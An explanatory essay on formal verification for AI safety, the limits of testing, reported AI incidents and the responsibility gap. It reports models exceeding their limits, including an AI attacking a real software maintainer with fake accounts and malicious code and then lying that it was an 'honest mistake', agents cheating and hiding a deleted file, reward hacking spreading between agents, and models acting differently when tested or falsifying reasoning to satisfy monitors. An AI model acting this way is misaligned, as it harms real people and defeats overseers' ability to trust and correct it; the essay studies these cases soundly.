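David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general framework called Guaranteed Safe AI in 2024. It combines a world model, a specification of acceptable effects on the world, and a verifier. The verifier provides a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

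In Omohundro's version, a gatekeeper stands between the AI and whatever it controls. The AI has to supply an action and a proof that the action meets the specification. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is usually much easier, so a simple, trusted program can check the actions of a far more capable, untrusted one. The halting problem doesn't prevent this, because the gatekeeper can refuse any action that comes without a proof.

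The British research agency ARIA funds work on these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up. The original plan was to develop a mathematical language for world models and specifications, train AI systems to use it, and try the result on problems such as balancing an electricity grid. In 2025 ARIA shifted its emphasis from training special systems to developing tools that ordinary frontier models could use. Until then, the programme had mainly produced mathematics, prototype tools and studies of possible uses.

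### A speed command and a braking distance

A vehicle shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a network sets its speed, and a parked lorry stands d metres ahead. The specification is that the vehicle never hits the lorry. In the world model, a vehicle that brakes fully from v metres per second travels

v² / (2μg)

metres before it stops. Here g is 9.8, the acceleration due to gravity, and μ measures the friction between the tyres and the road.

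Every half second the network proposes a speed. Let v be the higher of that speed and the current one. The gatekeeper passes the command only if

0.5v + v² / (2μg) ≤ d,

and otherwise applies the brakes. On dry asphalt μ is about 0.7. If the lorry is 30 metres away and v is 15, the left side is 7.5 + 16.4 = 23.9, so the gatekeeper passes the command. If v is 20, the left side is 39.2, and the vehicle brakes.

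The proof uses an invariant: the vehicle never needs more distance to stop than it has left. This is true when the vehicle is standing still behind the lorry. In the half second after an approved command, it travels at most 0.5v metres, so it still has at least the v²/(2μg) metres it needs to stop. While it brakes, every metre it travels reduces the distance it needs by a metre. The invariant therefore always holds, so the vehicle never reaches the lorry, whatever speeds the network chooses.

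But the proof does depend on μ. Suppose wet leaves have reduced the friction to 0.3 and the gatekeeper still uses 0.7. It approves a speed of 15 metres per second 30 metres from the lorry and starts braking half a second later, with 22.5 metres left. The vehicle now needs 38.3 metres to stop, so it hits the lorry at 9.6 metres per second, or about 35 kilometres an hour. The crash happens even though every step of the proof is valid, because the proof assumed a friction of 0.7.

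The designers could assume the friction of ice, about 0.1. The highest speed the gatekeeper would allow at 30 metres would then fall from 17.1 to 7.2 metres per second, which most people would find too slow on a dry day. They could measure the friction instead, but then the proof would depend on the sensor working correctly. They could also accept a small probability of collision. If the friction is lower than assumed on at most one stop in 100,000, and everything else in the model is right, the risk of a collision is at most one in 100,000 per stop. That figure would come from road measurements, and further proof could not improve it.

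The example also has a safe fallback, since the vehicle can stop. A mathematician loses only time when Lean rejects a proof. An aircraft has to keep flying even when its gatekeeper lacks a proof, so the gatekeeper's designers need a second controller that they have already proved safe.

### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification would not give strong guarantees against the main threats from AI in the near term. Omohundro answered him in an online discussion that other readers joined.

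Dickson's basic objection is that proofs are about symbols and not about the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the program would not fail because of its own bugs. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

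Omohundro replied that engineers already use simplified rules to deal with the physical world. There are about five million bridges, and very few fall down. An AI system could design a bridge and prove in Lean that the design follows the engineers' rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer. Another reader objected that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably find a design that obeys every rule and still fails. Omohundro agreed that current rules would not withstand such an opponent, and said that specifications would have to cover every attack available to a defined class of adversaries. This is a large concession, because nobody has written such a specification for bridges, and a powerful AI system is very good at finding what a specification leaves out.

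Dickson also argued that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, someone would have to simulate its effects on a human body of about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Omohundro replied that nobody had proposed this. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesiser makes nothing else. That answers the objection, because the proof no longer has to cover effects on the human body. But the board must decide which sequences are safe and may make mistakes, and researchers who need a new sequence have to wait for approval.

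Even a perfect model needs data about the present state of the world, and Dickson doubts that anyone can collect enough. Mapping a millionth of a human brain took Google's scientists years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Omohundro answered that designers can't prevent every physical failure but can put a limit on its probability and on the damage it does. In a discussion of the container ship that lost power in 2024 and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore, one reader pointed out that nobody can model a ship's power supply down to its atoms, and that a circuit diagram leaves out power failures. Omohundro suggested verified records of where the ship's parts came from and how its crew maintained them, an anchor that drops automatically, and tugboats. These precautions are sensible, but designers would still have to estimate the probability of a power failure from experience with ships.

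Dickson accepted that AI would help to write proofs. He doubted that it would help much with models and specifications until it was far more capable than people, which would be too late. Omohundro expected AI to translate textbooks, manuals and design rules into formal language. Omohundro was right about how quickly proofs would become easy to produce, as Claude's 180 million lines show. But those proofs concern compiled code on a modelled processor, and people design processors to follow exact rules. The proofs are little evidence of whether AI can produce equally reliable models of roads, cells or people.

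Finally, Dickson asked how anyone could know that the machine they are using is the one in the proof. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the computer at the other end. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware with sensors that erase its secret keys if anyone tampers with it, so that an altered machine can no longer identify itself as the original. This would make substitution much harder. But whether the sensors detect every kind of tampering is a question about the physical world, and people would have to test it by trying to break the hardware.

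### Narrow machines and open-ended agents

Omohundro's argument is stronger than Dickson's for machines whose dangerous actions all pass through one point. A gatekeeper can check a DNA sequence against a list before allowing a synthesiser to make it. Compiled code either stays within its memory or doesn't. Engineers can measure friction on many roads and leave a safety margin. Dickson is right that the resulting guarantee is about a model of the world, but so are the calculations behind bridges, and people can judge from experience how good the model is.

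Dickson's objections are much stronger for an agent that writes emails, runs code and deals with strangers. A company could prove that its agent writes only to approved addresses and never spends more than £500 a day. But whether an email will mislead a customer depends on what the customer believes and does next. Nobody has a world model for that, and there is no agreed specification of honesty either. The company could restrict the agent to a list of approved replies, but the agent would then lose most of its usefulness.

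Limiting each action may also fail to limit the combined effect. An agent that never breaks the daily limit can still spend £182,500 in a year. The company can add a yearly limit, but the proof will still cover only the combinations that somebody thought to exclude.

The guarantee also fails if the agent can act without going through the gatekeeper. An agent that can run code on the same computer might find a bug in the gatekeeper, like the one in Lean that let the false Collatz proof through, or find another route to the network. The company therefore has to prove that the computer offers no other route. That is a claim about ordinary software, and proving it is within reach of current methods. The company would still have to trust the hardware and the people who hold the passwords.

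## How much evidence is enough to answer for a system

Nobody can yet prove that an AI agent will never send a misleading email. A company that wants to use an agent has to rely on tests and experience, and somebody has to decide when there is enough of both. A few hundred tests can reveal a common failure, but ruling out a rare one may take more tests than anyone can run.

### What testing alone can show

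Suppose a system fails on each run with probability p, whatever happened on the other runs. The chance that it completes n runs without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the chance of n clean runs is about 5% when the failure rate p is 3/n, and lower when p is higher. So if a tester sees n clean runs, either the failure rate is below 3/n or the result had at most a 1 in 20 chance of happening. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. It is 1% after 300 clean runs and 0.1% after 3,000.

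The same formula works for hours of operation. Aviation authorities want any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance defines as a probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. To show this by testing, engineers would need 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, used calculations like this to argue that testing cannot show that software fails so rarely.

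Littlewood and Strigini also worked out that if all someone knows about a system is that it has run for t hours without failing, a reasonable estimate of the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After a year without failure, the estimated chance of avoiding failure is 98% for the next week, 50% for the next year, and about 1% for the next century.

Adding a backup program doesn't much reduce the testing needed. If two programs each fail in one hour out of 100,000, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that engineers would have to show that the failures are independent, which takes about as much testing as before.

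Language models are easier to run at this scale because their owners can run many copies at once. A service that answers 100 million requests a day completes 3 billion in a month, enough, if none fails, to bound the failure rate at one in a billion. But those requests come from customers, so the evidence arrives only after release. Failures can also go unnoticed. If a monitor catches only a share d of them, the bound after n apparently clean runs rises from 3/n to 3/(dn). When the British government's AI Security Institute measured how often models cheated in its tests, it checked its automated monitor against examples people had identified by hand, but still described the resulting rates as lower bounds. Mechanistic estimates could one day reduce the number of runs needed, but so far they work only for networks with random weights.

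### When the next run differs from the last

The bound of 3/n holds only if the runs are independent and the conditions stay the same. Repeated runs of one scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so 300 successes in one scenario are little evidence of how a model will handle others.

The rate also depends on which runs a tester counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during tests. The company found three of them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only those three and a fourth it had identified in the meantime, a rate of one in 120 million. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough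 signs of internet access for a closer look, so the second rate is lower mostly because the models rarely had the opportunity. A company cannot use either rate to predict how often its own agent would do the same.

Testing can also underestimate a model's failure rate if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, its failure rate in testing is 0.5%. It then has a 22% chance of completing 300 test runs without a failure, in which case the tester would calculate an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate, a fifth of the rate in real use. If it recognises every test, it will never fail one, however many are run. Interpretability readings in system cards can show how often a model recognises a test, but not yet how much its behaviour changes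 as a result.

### The attack on a software maintainer

UK AISI gives models cybersecurity challenges in which they must break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute used to run these tests with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what the models could do. In July 2026, some of the models attacked real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in this way in 9 of its 43 runs.

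UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious case. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that an outside developer warned about the code. Mythos 5 called the code an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it, and tried to add it again. The maintainer never approved the change, and UK AISI found no real-world harm.

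The model had called the maintainer a "persona", as if the person were part of the exercise. To test whether this mistake explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the case with different information. During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The team took the summary from just before the malicious submission, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

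The researchers used each edited summary in two ways. In one set of runs, Mythos 5 continued the task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator produced the results of its commands so that nothing reached the internet. In the other, they asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behavior did not change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting those in which it prepared further harmful actions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

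Asking Mythos 5 whether the attack was acceptable would have led to the wrong prediction of its behaviour. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they stated that an attack would harm real people. This gap between answers and behaviour depends partly on the question, and was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

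Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers to that question, it cited a file in the project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. In 12%, it cited the date being in 2026, which was the actual year. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, and all of them supported the conclusion that allowed the task to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, though they acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect.

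To see how common the behaviour is, they also built 100 simulated scenarios and ran each several times with eight models.

| Model | Runs | Share in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

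The 3/n bound for Opus 5.5 is 1%, but its 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios. If attempts at the same scenario usually end the same way, the 300 runs count as only about 100 independent ones, and the bound is 3%. For GPT-5.5, the bound is 0.6% if all 500 runs are independent. However, when GPT-5.5 did not go ahead, its written reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than harm or the rules, so it could go ahead more often if attacks became easier.

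The newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while UK AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test. The published rates do not show which explanation is right.

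Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it might have been more careful if it had believed they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take such misbehaviour seriously, because Mythos 5 also called its target simulated while attacking a real person.

### What a cheating rate predicts

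The security company Gray Swan publishes its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example of cheating. An agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

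If the next run is picked at random from the same scenarios, the cheating rates are good predictions. A prediction that the agent will not cheat should be right 99.2% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 92% of the time for Gemini 4 Neon. Over 100 such runs, the chance of at least one cheat is about 55% for Astra and 99.98% for Neon.

But the next run is usually a particular task, and the cheating rate for that task may be far from the average over scenarios. An average of 0.8% could mean that the model cheats 0.8% of the time in every scenario, or 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. A model could score 8.0% by cheating every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents customers from checking how closely the scenarios resemble their own work.

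The low score is also based on few observed failures. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs, and 0.8% would be a single cheat. There must have been more runs, because another model scored 1.1%, which is not a multiple of 0.8%. But even 1,000 runs would contain only about eight cheats at a rate of 0.8%.

Cheating rates can rise sharply when agents work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that estimated its risk by multiplying the 2% rate by the number of agents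 would badly underestimate it, because one cheat makes others more likely.

A cheating rate also doesn't measure how much damage the cheating does. Cawley (2026) quotes the claim used as the article's title, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The claim is plausible, but a low-stakes test can't show how often the same model would cheat when more depends on the result. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports UK AISI's warning that even if the cheating rate stays constant, the harm could grow as models become more capable, because they could find more damaging methods that are harder to detect.

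### What authorities and developers ask for

Since nobody can test software enough to confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, aviation authorities examine how engineers developed it. Under the standard DO-178C, developers of the most critical programs must connect every requirement to the code that carries it out, and test every condition that can change a decision in the code. The standard assigns no failure rate to the finished program. It also fits neural networks badly, because nobody can connect a requirement to a particular weight, and a network runs nearly the same code for every input, so a single test covers most of it.

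In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for learned components. It asks an applicant to

- define the conditions in which the component will operate,
- show that the training and test data represent those conditions,
- estimate how well performance on the test data will carry over to new data,
- show that small changes to an input do not upset the output, and
- monitor whether the component stays within the defined conditions in service.

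The guidance covers components that assist people or share a task with them, and whose weights don't change during use. Formal proofs of local robustness could provide part of the evidence.

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models, focus on how much damage a model could do. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses whether the model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement reach levels the company calls High and Critical, which affect the model's safeguards and release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced new safety practices in August after finding that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic said that month that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. By September, OpenAI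 planned to release Astra broadly but initially limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Testing time can be very short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before using its agents more widely inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared only after the review, during monitored internal use. The institute therefore recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them continuously and renewing permission to use them at intervals.

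The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, it calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and for people who can oversee the system and stop it.

| | Aviation authorities | Frontier developers | EU AI Act, for the most capable general models |
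|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the assessment | One component in one type of aircraft | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Large-scale risks |
| Conditions of use | Known in advance | Mostly open | Mostly open |
| Numerical limit on failures | 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures of aircraft systems, none for software alone | Generally none | None |
| Who decides on release | The authority | The developer | The developer, though the European Commission can intervene |

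Aviation authorities can demand stronger evidence largely because each component has a narrow job. Nobody can list all the conditions in which a general-purpose agent will operate, so its developer can't complete even the first item on EASA's list. A company that uses the agent for one task, with a fixed set of tools, could come much closer.

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think the evidence is too weak to vouch for their companies' strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They say that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be solved, while others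 want the companies to stop training new models. The sources also say that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy monitors.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

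Anonymous accounts give no failure rates, and outsiders can't check the tests behind them. But public evidence supports Anthropic's point about internal models. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI attributes its most severe known incident, a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, mainly to a research model that it used only internally. Fewer people can misuse a model that is kept from customers, but the model can still do harm if it has internet access.

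### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People can fairly blame someone for an outcome only if that person knew enough and had enough control to prevent it. The maker of an ordinary machine usually has both the knowledge and the control. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, which its maker did not write and may be unable to foresee. If the machine then does harm, it would be unfair to blame the maker, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

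Matthias was thinking especially of machines that keep learning while in use. Most language models have fixed weights, so their makers can at least test the exact network they release. But OpenAI writes that misaligned behaviour can lead to outcomes developers may not have anticipated, which is close to Matthias's premise.

Someone who chooses to use a system can be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing the particular accident, just as a driver who closes their eyes on a motorway is. Staff at UK AISI could not have known which maintainer Mythos 5 would attack, but they knew they had connected a capable hacking agent to the open internet with some safety filters off.

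Test results let us estimate the risk someone accepted. A company that releases an agent after 300 clean runs has not ruled out a failure rate of 1%. If the agent then carries out a million tasks, the company has accepted the possibility of 10,000 failures. It can't plead that failure was unforeseeable, although it may not have known which tasks would go wrong. Once a company has published a report of an attack involving its agent, an operator who gives a similar agent the same access can't claim that nobody had thought of such an attack.

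This reply closes much of the gap, but not all. A company may test thoroughly, limit the agent's access and still meet a kind of failure no one had imagined. The relevant knowledge may also be split among a developer, a tester and a customer, none of whom knew enough to see the danger.

Courts can also make someone pay for harm without asking whether they could have foreseen it. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), English judges held a mill owner liable after water from his new reservoir broke through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless. Later judges limited the rule to foreseeable kinds of damage, but they did not require the particular accident to be foreseeable.

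The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was at fault. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, provided it is likely. In most cases, however, makers escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might use this defence for a rare failure in an opaque network, and the responsibility gap would then reappear in the law.

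Compensation also leaves some of Matthias's problem unsolved. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the lack of someone to blame is only one of several responsibility gaps. People who are harmed may also want an explanation, and the public may want officials to account for their decisions. An insurer can pay for the damage an agent's email causes even if no one can explain why the agent wrote it.

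Better prediction would make it easier to judge what a company knew when it released a system, but predictability alone does not settle who is responsible. A friend who has returned every borrowed book, for example, will probably return the next one, and still deserves thanks for it. John Stuart Mill argued in the nineteenth century that a person can be free even if others are certain what that person will choose. Unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone either. An operator who raises a language model's temperature makes its replies less predictable, but is still just as responsible for what the model does.
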